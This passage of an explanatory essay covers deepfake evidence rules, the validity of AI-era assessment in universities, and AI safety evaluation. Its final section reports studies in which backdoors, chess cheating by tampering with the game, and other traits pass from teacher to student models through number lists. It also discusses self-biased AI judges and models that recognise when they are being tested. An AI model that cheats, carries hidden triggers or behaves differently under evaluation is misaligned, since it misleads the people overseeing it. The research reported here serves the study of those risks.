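The landlord couldn't shift the burden just by calling the recording a deepfake. But if the landlord showed that the original file was missing and that the call supposedly took place during a flight, the tenant would need stronger evidence than the friend's, such as the phone itself, the phone company's records or a neighbour who overheard the call. If the judge thought the recording only 40% likely to be genuine, the ordinary rule could still let the jury hear it, because a reasonable jury might disagree, but Rule 901(c) would keep it out.

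It isn't clear how much evidence the landlord would need to shift the burden. Shapiro asked how anyone could show fabrication if deepfakes are undetectable. Capra suggested indirect signs, such as which device the file came from. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, thought a challenge might be fairly easy to make, since a defendant could swear not to be the person in a video. If a sworn denial is enough, anyone willing to risk a perjury charge can shift the burden. If more is required, an innocent person who never had access to the original file may have nothing else to offer.

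The draft also covers only fakes made with generative AI. This limit based on origin is harder to defend than the one in Rule 707. If the tenant had made the threat by splicing together two real calls by hand, the landlord would suffer just as much, but the tenant would face the easier standard. Furman raised the possibility of covering every alleged fake, which would also remove the need to define generative AI. Capra had reservations because AI fakes are easier to make and harder to detect, and because the change would disturb settled law, including the rules for social media posts.

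AI-generated images can also be authentic evidence. In child exploitation cases, prosecutors sometimes offer images they acknowledge are AI-generated. Capra explained that Rule 901(c) wouldn't apply, because prosecutors aren't presenting the images as something they are not.

### Fakes that have reached the courts

Deepfake disputes still seem to be rare in US federal courts. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed all federal trial judges, and 931 (45%) replied. Only 15 of them (about 1.6%) had dealt with a deepfake challenge. The committee treated the low number as a reason to wait. However, the survey counted challenges, so it would have missed any fake that nobody questioned. A narrow majority of the judges who hadn't dealt with a deepfake challenge still wanted the rules changed.

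Some judges have already found or suspected fakes. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California court concluded that videos appeared to be AI-generated and imposed terminating sanctions, which end a case as punishment. The federal survey identified a defendant who had pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice for fabricating audiovisual evidence. The fabrication had led to another person's indictment. The deepfake issue came up only at sentencing, and no court ruled on it.

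Judges can reach opposite results under the existing rules. A New York appeals court excluded a video as a deepfake that nobody had adequately authenticated. A dissenting judge objected that this would force parties to prove in every case that their videos weren't fake. A federal court in Virginia faced a credible claim that a different video was a deepfake, but decided that a witness's testimony was enough to authenticate it.

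Capra thinks Rule 901(c) would change both results. Presumably, the New York challenger would have had to produce evidence of fabrication first, and the witness in the Virginia case would no longer have been enough to authenticate the evidence.

### Genuine recordings dismissed as fake

As people learn about deepfakes, liars can more easily claim that a genuine recording is fake, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend". In *R. v. Medow*, an Ontario court heard claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. The judge accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving, but rejected the claims because nothing supported them.

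US judges can already stop some of these tactics. In a 2021 case against the city of Troy, New York, a defence lawyer told the jury without basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The court reversed the judgment in the defendant's favour. In another case, an appeals court agreed that a jury shouldn't see a demonstration of how easily someone could fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in dispute.

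The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, released guidance on suspected deepfakes on 20 October 2026, according to *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026). The guidance creates no new law. As the lawyer Kyla Lee summarises it in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026), anyone who calls a recording fake should have some evidence, such as unexplained edits, a missing original or a reason why someone would fabricate it.

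The council also wants judges to ask who is vouching for the recording. A witness who says "I received this video from another person" has shown only that the file exists. Neither metadata nor a signed provenance record can show that the original scene was real. Commercial deepfake detectors are useful for screening but can't settle whether a recording is authentic, and a party that relies on one should have an expert explain its error rates.

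### Ontario's planned rules

Ontario is preparing its own rules for civil cases. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported on 3 November that the drafting committee had sent the rules to the attorney general and expected to have revised text that month. Like the American drafts, the rules deal separately with evidence that a party admits is AI-generated and evidence that may be a deepfake.

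If a party discloses that AI produced evidence, the court may ask for the system's name, training data, inputs and prompts, along with proof that the result is valid and reliable. Rule 707, by contrast, applies only if the evidence is also offered without an expert.

Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the drafting committee, is particularly concerned about prompts. A question about an employee's productivity may get a different answer from one about the employee's lack of productivity. In the accounting example, a request for proof of the bookkeeper's fraud might produce more accusations than a request for unusual payments. Prompts can also reveal a lawyer's strategy, so parties wouldn't automatically have to disclose them, but the court could refuse to admit the evidence if they withheld the prompts.

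Under Ontario's approach, AI-generated material is presumed inadmissible if the court finds that a party submitted it without disclosing its origin. Rule 901(c) would shift the burden earlier, once there was enough evidence for a reasonable person to find fabrication. Ontario's approach would better protect someone whose genuine recording is challenged as fake, but could be harsher on someone who innocently used AI and didn't disclose it.

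Suppose the tenant had used an AI tool to remove traffic noise from a genuine call. Depending on the final wording, the court might presume the cleaned recording inadmissible. The Canadian Judicial Council's guidance suggests a more precise test, which is to ask for the original and check whether the tool only made the words clearer or filled in missing ones.

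## Education, where a grade certifies who did the work

A court that doubts a cleaned-up recording can ask for the original, but an examiner has to infer from the finished text what an essay's author understood, because there is no original that would show it.

Judging work by its content alone fails in education. Suppose two students hand in the same excellent essay on inflation. One spent three weeks on it, while the other pasted the question into a chatbot and didn't read the answer. A teacher who judges only the essay must give both the same mark. But a bank that hires the second student because of that mark gets someone who can't explain inflation.

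The accountability rules that suit journals and courts don't solve this problem. A student can check every fact in a chatbot's essay, sign it and accept the penalty for errors, and still be unable to write a paragraph alone.

### Validity and cheating

Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Validity matters more than cheating* that universities should treat cheating as part of the broader problem of validity, or whether a mark shows what it is meant to show. Cheating makes marks less valid, but measures against it can too, such as technology that stops some cheats but creates problems for inclusion.

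A mark can be invalid even if nobody cheats. If a statistics course allows AI in coursework, a student can pass by having a model do every exercise. The student has broken no rule, but the pass doesn't show that they can analyse data. A student who copies a friend's answers in a practice quiz has been dishonest, but if the quiz doesn't count towards the final grade, that grade is just as informative.

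On this view, unenforceable bans also do harm because, as Ansari points out following Dawson and colleagues, people interpret marks as if every student had obeyed. Even an accurate detector can give examiners false confidence in the work it doesn't flag. If a model wrote 40 of 100 essays and a detector caught 30 of them, the model would still have written ten of the 70 unflagged essays.

Cheating still matters for reasons other than validity. Honest students lose out when others break the rules, and a nursing school may care about a student's honesty as well as their knowledge. But even if a university caught every cheat, it would still have to decide what coursework done within the rules proves about a student.

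### What students can learn from the rules

Of the 55 policy documents that Ansari collected, only four ban AI by default, and only one, from United Arab Emirates University, requires teachers to use AI detectors. Thirty-two don't mention detectors. Of the other 22, 16 reject detectors, five treat a score as only one indication, and one relies on lockdown or invigilation instead.

These counts describe a small, uneven sample that leans towards Britain and includes nine documents from King's College London and about ten sets of publishers' rules for authors. A language model proposed the codes, and Ansari alone reviewed them. Written policies also don't show what teachers do. Ansari's case against detectors relies heavily on outdated tests from 2023.

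*Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (Poudyal, 2026) tested whether written rules give students a clear answer about AI use. It applied 15 imaginary cases to the public rules of 20 Australian universities, making 300 combinations. It classified 40% as clearly prohibited, 32% as possible breaches and 9% as permitted with conditions. In the other 19%, the rules gave no defensible answer. The table shows how many universities fell into each category for six of the cases.

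| What the student does | Permitted with conditions | Possible breach | Clearly prohibited | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has AI write an outline and declares it | 4 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Has AI rewrite the language and declares it | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Keeps one AI-written paragraph and declares it | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Uses a largely AI-written first draft and declares it | 4 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Finds sources with AI and checks them | 3 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
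| Has AI write an outline when the task forbids AI | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The rules are clearer about AI-written text that stays in the essay than about AI help with planning it. This is a problem for examiners because an outline can contain most of the thinking. The universities agreed completely only when the task itself banned AI, although a clear ban is no easier to enforce than a vague one.

A second person independently classified 75 of the combinations and agreed with the original classification in only 57% of them, so the exact counts are uncertain. The disagreement also suggests that two students could read the same rules in good faith and reach different conclusions.

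University guidance is clearer when it includes a default rule. Curtin University's guidance requires written permission to use AI, and it leaves only one of the 15 cases without a clear answer. RMIT University's guidance refers students to their course requirements but has no rule for courses that don't mention AI, and it leaves ten cases without a clear answer.

In *Wording Matters*, Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) examined how the phrasing of rules affects the people who follow or enforce them. They identified nine common rules in documents from 101 American universities, then interviewed 20 students and 20 teachers about them. Every university had a document telling students to check with their instructor. One student preferred not to ask, for fear of learning that AI was forbidden while everyone else was using it. A teacher pointed out that individual approval is impractical in a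 class of 200.

Rules that called it dishonest to pass off AI text as one's own made some students want to hide their use. "I pretend not to use it," one said. Rules that made students accountable for errors in AI output seemed to encourage them to take responsibility, and several said they already checked what a model gave them. But the study relied on the accounts of 40 people and didn't randomly assign different wordings to different classes, so it can't show how much wording changes behaviour. More openness also wouldn't make the marks valid, because a student can honestly declare that a model did all the work.

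### Better homework without better exam results

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the mathematics trial mentioned in the first section, which took place at a high school in Turkey. An early version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised it and then took a closed-book exam on very similar problems.

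The researchers assigned whole classes to practise with books only, with a chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers. Teachers had supplied the hint-giving version with correct solutions and common mistakes. Scores in the table are out of 100, and each chatbot's score is the books-only average plus that chatbot's estimated effect.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
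|---|---|---|
| Books only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 5 points out of 100. The hint-giving version raised practice scores by 127% and made no clear difference to exam scores. A teacher who judged by practice work would have thought the students with the hint-giving version knew more than twice as much as the students with books. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't realise they had done worse on the exam.

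The exam came immediately after the practice, so the trial can't show whether the loss lasted. The trial covered one subject at one school, and GPT-4 answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time. A better model might explain the mathematics better, or it might lead students to do even less of the work themselves.

Other studies find that AI improves homework more reliably than unaided results. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports an experiment with 153 students learning to write proofs, in which early access to AI raised homework scores by 2.56 points. On a midterm without AI, the students with early access averaged 70.0 and the others 71.5, which isn't a significant difference. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students whose homework scores rose and closed-book exam scores fell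 after they adopted AI. That study wasn't randomised, so factors other than AI may have contributed.

AI can also help students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test they took without it immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Their essays were also rated higher.

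The gains lasted for students who mainly asked AI to explain things, but faded for those who had it write for them. This comparison is much weaker than the main result, because the second group was only 9% of the AI users and students chose how to use the tool. It still illustrates the examiner's problem, since students who had AI write for them handed in better essays than students without AI, but had lost that advantage a week later when they wrote alone.

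### One course that switched to a supervised exam

Brattli, Utne and Lynch examined what happened to grades when a Norwegian university replaced a take-home exam with a supervised one. Their study, *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), covers 1,066 students who took a compulsory course in organisation and leadership over five years. From 2021 to 2024, students could use any resources, including AI once it was available. In 2025, they sat a closed-book exam in person. The course content, grading criteria and main examiner stayed the same.

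The failure rate in 2025 was 18.4%, up from roughly 3% to 6% in earlier years according to the paper, or 2.1% to 5.7% according to Ansari. The share of top grades hardly changed. Brattli, Utne and Lynch think AI had probably helped some weak students pass the take-home exam, whether or not those students broke any rules.

However, the failure rate was already low in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't be the only reason that fewer students failed the take-home exams. In the 2025 exam, students also had no books or notes and faced added time pressure and the stress of an exam hall. The researchers had no data on who had used AI, so they can't separate these causes.

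Large gaps between supervised and unsupervised marks also appeared before most students were using AI in exams. In *Cheat sites and artificial intelligence usage in online introductory physics courses* (2023), students averaged 83% in online exams and 54% on campus. They reported an average AI use of only 8% in the online exams. Solutions to nine of the ten questions on the last online exam were available within about a minute on Chegg, a homework-help site.

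*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) gives better evidence that supervision affects AI use. It compares the time students spent on mathematics word problems, which are easy to give to a chatbot, with the time they spent on graph problems, which are harder to give to one. After ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems in unsupervised tests, but not in supervised ones. This suggests that some students used AI when unsupervised, though it doesn't identify which ones.

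### The disputed midterm at Brown

In spring 2026, Roberto Serrano, an economics professor at Brown University, set a take-home midterm for the first time. According to Fortune (2026), he wanted to spare students who were still traumatised by a shooting on campus. The exam was closed-book, but he trusted students to follow that rule.

*What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) reports that the 86 students averaged 96 out of 100 and about 40 got full marks. Serrano's previous midterms, which he considered easier, had averaged between 65 and 80. Many students proved one result with the same convoluted argument, and ChatGPT produced that argument too when he gave it the questions. His suspicion came from these patterns rather than from an AI detector.

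Serrano announced that the final exam would be supervised, and that the midterm would count only if the two sets of grades roughly matched. Eighteen students then dropped the course and nine skipped the final. The remaining 59 averaged 48.8 on the final, compared with 95.7 on the midterm. Serrano discarded the midterm, made the final worth 80% of the grade and lowered the pass mark to 40. He said publicly that at least 50 students had used AI without permission, and complained that the university's response was inadequate.

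Some people thought exam nerves or a harder final could explain the drop, so Topaz and Bahl checked the correlation between students' two scores, which is 0 if the scores are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. The correlation was 0.06. Nerves or harder questions would lower scores, but students who did well on one exam should still tend to do well on the other, which would give a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.7.

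Something had therefore almost eliminated the link between scores on the two exams. AI-written midterm answers would do that, but so would a final that tested largely different knowledge. It is impossible to tell from the scores which happened or who, if anyone, used AI. Even if Serrano was right about 50 students, accusing a student picked at random from the class of 86 would be wrong 42% of the time.

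Serrano settled the grades by discarding the midterm for everyone. Because this was a decision about what the exam was worth, he didn't need to prove that any particular student had cheated. It was fairer than punishing people because of a statistical pattern, which, like a detector's flag, is only a reason to investigate. But honest students still lost a mark they had earned.

Some universities are avoiding the problem by setting fewer take-home exams. The number of scheduled take-home finals at Princeton fell from 168 in spring 2025 to 49 a year later, according to figures that Topaz and Bahl cite.

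### One essay task in five versions

A teacher who wants to keep written assignments can change the task. Ansari distinguishes changes that add friction from changes that provide assurance. Friction makes AI less useful, for instance by requiring local data, very recent material or a personal reflection. Assurance establishes what the student can do. Friction becomes less effective as models improve, while a supervised or oral check depends much less on what models can do.

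Ansari illustrates this with an assignment on the psychologist Albert Bandura's social learning theory, which holds that people learn partly by watching others.

| Version | The task | What a model can do | What the mark can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Describe the theory in 500 words | All of it | Almost nothing about the student |
| B | Use two set studies to compare it with another theory and judge which better explains a supplied case | Draft a plausible answer | Little more than A |
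| C | Submit a research question, search plan, notes, drafts and a reflection | Help to recreate these afterwards | How the student worked, if a short oral or supervised check confirms it |
| D | Find and correct the errors in an AI-written account | Criticise the account as well | The student's judgement of AI output, with the same kind of check |
| E | Write an essay, then defend particular choices in it aloud | Write the essay but not take the oral | The quality of the essay and the student's understanding of it |

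The main protection in Version B, which looks much harder than A, is that the case is unfamiliar to the model. A student can get around this by pasting the case and both studies into a chatbot. Version C requires more written work, which a model can also produce. Version D suits a course that aims to teach students to check AI output, but an unsupervised student can ask a second model to do the checking.

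Version E is the strongest of the five, but it doesn't quite prove authorship. A student could have a model write the essay, study it for two days and defend it well. This may not matter in a psychology course, because the student now understands Bandura, but it would matter a great deal in a writing course, where the teacher would need to watch the student write.

Gonsalves, whose research on AI declarations came up earlier, doesn't accept that friction is temporary, arguing that tasks tied to a practical situation and personal experience are more resilient because AI struggles with them. Ansari replies that this argument relies on evidence from 2023 and that current tools can complete many such tasks. Ansari also cites a small experiment at two British universities in which making tasks more realistic didn't help markers recognise AI work. Nobody has yet tested whether Ansari's framework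 makes marks more valid.

### Exams, oral defences and staff time

An invigilated exam shows what a student can do in one room within a fixed time. It works well for testing whether a student can solve an equation unaided, but it can't replace a six-month dissertation. Students can still cheat in an exam hall, but they can't hand the whole task to a model as they could at home. Monitoring students by webcam is a weaker substitute, and Ansari reports that there is little peer-reviewed evidence that it detects misconduct.

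Teachers can also allow AI in a supervised exam and still control which tools students use. *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering* (2026) compares three supervised open-book exams taken by a class of 43. The students averaged 52.5% when they could use the course's AI assistant, and 53.5% and 52.3% when they couldn't. The teachers had designed the AI exam to require more than the assistant could answer directly, so these averages don't show how AI would affect scores on an ordinary exam.

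An oral defence lets the examiner follow up a vague answer. If a student's essay claims that children copied aggressive adults, the examiner can ask what the experiment compared and what result would have counted against the theory. Ansari warns that improvised questions give inconsistent evidence. Examiners need to plan their questions around what the course is meant to teach and use them the same way with every student.

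The main drawback of oral exams is the staff time they take. If 200 students each have a 15-minute oral and the examiner spends another five minutes per student writing notes, the orals take 67 hours with one examiner or 133 staff hours with two, in addition to marking the essays. A two-hour written exam for the same students, with one invigilator for every 40, takes ten staff hours to supervise, plus the marking.

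The university could instead pick 40 of the 200 students at random for an oral exam, which would take one examiner about 13 hours. Anyone who submitted an essay they didn't understand would have a one-in-five chance of having to explain it. That might deter some of them, but the university would learn nothing about the 160 students it didn't examine.

### Disabled students and second-language speakers

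Supervision can make marks less valid for some students. A student with a stammer may know the theory but run out of time in a 15-minute oral. Someone working in a second language may understand a question but need longer to answer it. The mark then partly measures fluency or speed, which the course may not be meant to test. Replacing detectors with orals can therefore reduce the risk that non-native speakers are wrongly flagged, but create a risk that they lose marks for slower or less fluent answers.

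Banning technology can cause similar harm. A blind student may need software that reads the questions aloud, and other students may depend on dictation. A university has to decide which functions would do the work the exam is testing. A history exam can allow dictation, for example, but not a program that also suggests arguments.

Ansari recommends giving students equivalent checks rather than identical ones. A student who can't fairly show their reasoning in an oral exam could respond to a written scenario under supervision, or work through a problem while an examiner watches. This takes more planning, and examiners must make sure the alternative tests the same ability. Extra time can also help, but not if the student's difficulty is with speaking itself.

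Letting students use AI freely can also be unfair, since some can pay for better tools. To address this, Uppsala University requires free access to approved tools whenever a course expects students to use AI.

### Separating secured and open work

Checking everything would be expensive, so some universities check only the most important abilities. The University of Sydney divides assessment into two lanes. Secure assessments are supervised and show what students can do themselves, while open assessments allow AI and show what students can produce with it. The university judges the validity of assessment across a whole degree, so not every assignment has to prove that a student worked alone.

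If a university combines coursework and exam marks into one average, high marks for AI-assisted coursework can offset a failed exam. Suppose open coursework counts for 60% of a course, a supervised exam counts for 40%, and the pass mark is 50. A student who gets 80 for AI-assisted coursework and 10 in the exam has an overall mark of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 10 = 52. They pass, even though the exam suggests that they can do almost none of the work unaided. The university could instead require students to pass the exam separately, or report the two marks separately so that an employer can see both.

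A separate pass requirement makes a student's result depend heavily on a few supervised hours. A student who is ill on the day could fail despite a year of good work, so the university would need to offer another attempt. It could also spread several short secured tests over the degree, which would cost more but be more reliable than one exam.

Curtis, whose criticism Ansari discusses, objects that two lanes force teachers to choose between banning AI and allowing any use of it. Curtis wants a third lane for limited use, such as letting students use AI to correct their grammar but not to generate arguments. This would be useful in many courses, since a student can learn to write an argument while getting help with spelling.

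The limit is hard to enforce on work done at home. Curtis would combine several kinds of evidence, including imperfect detectors. He rejects the claim by Dawson and colleagues that assessments which can't prevent AI use have little value when the stakes are high. Ansari thinks limits on unsupervised work only add friction unless the university also adds a check. An imperfectly enforced limit may be good enough for weekly exercises, which are mainly for practice. But if a final assessment is meant to show that a medical student can read an X-ray unaided, the university should watch the student do it.

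## AI safety evaluation and its use of AI-made data, judges and research

A safety evaluation is also an exam, taken by an AI model. Developers and outside organisations give the model tasks to find out whether it deceives users, cheats or helps with dangerous requests. They treat its answers as evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. But the evaluators also rely on AI for much of their own work. AI models may have written the tested model's training data and the exam questions, marked the answers and analysed the results, and some of them may come from the same company as the tested model.

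Material used in AI safety evaluation is usually machine-made, so it is more useful to ask which machine made it and whether anyone can check the result.

### Where models help to test models

The table lists five kinds of AI output that evaluators use, with what they can and can't learn by inspecting each one.

| What a model makes | What inspection can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Errors and unwanted content | Traits of the model that wrote the data |
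| Test questions | Unclear questions and wrong answers | Subjects that no question covers |
| Grades | Obvious misjudgements | A small but steady preference for certain models |
| Analysis code | Bugs that affect cases with known answers | Bugs that affect only unusual cases |
| Research reports | Wrong figures and faulty reasoning | Unreported failures, and mistakes that reviewers also make |

Suppose one model writes 500 questions to test whether a second model lies to customers. A person could review them all in a few days and remove the bad ones, but someone also has to compare the whole set with a separate list of the ways people use the second model. If every question is set in a shop, and the second model lies mainly about its own programming mistakes, the test will miss the problem even though each question is fine.

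Analysis code is easier to check, because the evaluators can add 50 transcripts in which a model clearly lies and see whether the code counts all 50.

Developers already use their own models for a lot of this work. Anthropic publishes an assessment called a system card with each major model. One card includes automated monitoring of the model's use inside the company, an automated audit of its behaviour and a section called "Claude's review of this assessment". The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports Peter Wildeford's concern that Claude models, including Opus 4.6 itself, did so much of the evaluation of Opus 4.6. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it. Related models could agree that one of them is safe because they all miss the same problem, though Anthropic's use of them doesn't show that the results were wrong.

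Models also often recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic tries to measure this recognition even when a model doesn't mention it.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another model, the teacher. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a trait from its teacher's text even when the text is unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning. *Nature* published a version of their study in 2026.

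Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which they repeated with 10,000 examples per dataset:

1. An instruction tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time.
2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
3. A filter removes every answer that is badly formatted or contains anything except numbers and separators.
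4. The researchers train the student on the remaining answers, without the instruction about the animal.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

When Nief and colleagues did this with wolves and a small Qwen model, the share of the student's answers containing "wolf" rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%, even though all 10,000 training examples contained only numbers.

In the original experiments, the teacher and student had to share a base model, the network that developers start from when they train a more specialised version. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a preference for owls passed between two copies of the same base model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

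Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for this condition. A simplified version starts with two identical networks, one of which becomes the teacher when training changes its weights by a small amount δ. For any input, let J be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The product of this change with δ shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

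δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the training step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. Training on numbers can therefore pass on part of the change that made the teacher favor owls. The argument holds only for small changes and identical starting weights, and it doesn't predict how strongly a particular trait will pass on.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises evidence that most of the signal is in a few "divergence tokens", the rare places where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. If researchers leave those tokens out of the training, most of the effect disappears. A reader cannot tell where these places are by looking at the text. For example, nothing about the number 412 shows that a teacher that loved cats would have written 417 instead.

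### Skills, triggers and cheating

Because a fondness for owls is harmless, Dubiński and colleagues tested more worrying traits. One was a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. They also trained a teacher to count letters and altered another to cheat at chess by tampering with the game. In each case, they filtered the teacher's output to remove any visible connection with the trait.

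| Trait | What the student learned from | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | Answers to unrelated instructions | 27.3% before training | 44.1% | 97.6% |
| Answering in French when the prompt has a female name | Lists of numbers | 0.0% with male names | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Trying to cheat at chess | Lists of numbers | 10.9% before training | 58.3% | Nearly 100% |

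When the teachers hadn't learned to cheat, students trained on their numbers tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games, so the numbers format alone didn't cause the increase.

For chess and French, however, the student learned from both the finished lists and the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely tokens at each step. Developers sometimes train models this way, but anyone who only downloads a dataset doesn't have those probabilities. With only the finished lists, the French backdoor needed 4.5 million of them and reached 17.0% at best. The researchers don't claim to know how often any of this happens in commercial training.

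The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their Qwen student with one standard instruction at the start of every prompt. When they removed that instruction before asking about animals, the rate of "wolf" answers fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. The result also depended on the size of the small add-on network they were training, and they found no effect when they trained all the model's weights. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find an effect when they trained all the weights of a much smaller model.

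Researchers also disagree about whether a shared base model is essential. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar result for letter counting. A Nemotron model trained on a Qwen teacher's text got 9.5% of the answers right, compared with 9.3% for a control, although it could learn the task when trained directly.

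In thousands of tests on small models, Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed from teacher to student much more often and more strongly when the two shared a base model, though weak transfer also occurred between different designs. When both used the same base model in the Pythia family, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control student, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, only 14% did, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

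### What a record of training data should include

Deleting every mention of owls or cheating doesn't remove the signal, because it isn't in the words. A developer could try to scramble it instead. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. But shuffling doesn't change how often each number appears, and when Tang and colleagues kept only those frequencies and drew new lists at random, Pythia student models still acquired 40% to 92% of the original preference.

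Better inspection might help. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify a hidden trait from the changes in the student's weights, without access to the training data. Relying on one new method would be risky, though, especially for traits that are harder to name than a favourite animal.

A record of where the data came from is useful even when inspection finds nothing. Suppose a developer discovers in March that a teacher model it has used since January cheats on tests. Searching the datasets the teacher wrote might not reveal any cheating, but a record would show every such dataset and every student model trained on them, so the developer could retest those students first.

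The label "AI-generated" is too vague for this purpose. The record needs to include the teacher's name, version and base model, and the instructions it received. The base model matters because the risk is much greater when the student has the same one. The record should also cover the teacher's training data, because testing the teacher is not enough to predict what its students will learn. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar measured preferences passed them on to students to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' training documents had expressed the preference.

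Developers can keep such records for data they generate themselves, but usually not for text collected from the web, where the author may have used any model without disclosing it.

### When a model marks its own answers

Evaluators often use a model to grade answers because people would need a long time to grade thousands of them. The simplest way to check whether a model judge favours its own answers is to count how often it ranks them above a competitor's, though a high count can also mean that its answers are better.

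*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measures AI judges' bias toward their own answers by comparing how a model ranks its answer with how other models rank it. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. If a model ranks its own answer second and the other seven rank it fifth on average, its bias is three places.

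All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The table gives four examples.

| Judge | Own answer ranked above competitors | Average rank from all eight judges | Bias in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.89 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 3.37 | 2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 4.30 | 2.94 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.99 | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 favored its own answers most often, but the other judges also liked them best, so this count alone doesn't show that it was the most biased. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own middling answers almost three places higher than the other judges did. Doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't yet clear which judges were more accurate.

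AI judges also favour answers from other models in their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older model families and gave no judge its own answers. Each family's answers still received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. One likely reason is familiarity, since judges found text from their own family easier to predict. Controlling for this reduced the measured effect by 61%.

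Precise marking criteria don't stop models from favouring their own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), models judged whether computer code would pass a set of tests, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the real results. GPT-5 wrongly passed code that had failed a test about 20 times as often when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. These mistakes were rare, since its verdicts were right 97% of the time overall. On a medical test with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 overestimated its own score by about 4 points compared with a panel of judges.

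### How much of the bias is real

Some of the reported self-preference may come from poor measurement. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies and attributed an average of 89.6% of the effect to uncertainty. Questions a model answers wrongly tend to be ones it finds hard, so it may also struggle to grade them and pick its own wrong answer by chance.

But guessing can't fully explain the medical results. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place each one at 4.5 on average. Guessing would therefore move a weak answer up, which might explain the slight bias of Qwen 3.8 27B. But it would move a strong answer down, and both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra placed their own strong answers higher than the other judges did.

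In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested for self-preference with writing style removed. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200, then judged one another's choices without reading any prose. Self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. This is consistent with the idea that judges respond to familiar writing.

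But a judge scored a selection about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the researchers said it was the judge's own than when they said another model had made it. The real source made almost no difference.

### Choosing and testing a judge

Hiding the author's name takes little effort and would prevent the effect that Chae and colleagues found, but it doesn't stop a judge from favouring familiar prose. In the medical study, revealing the names slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same questions.

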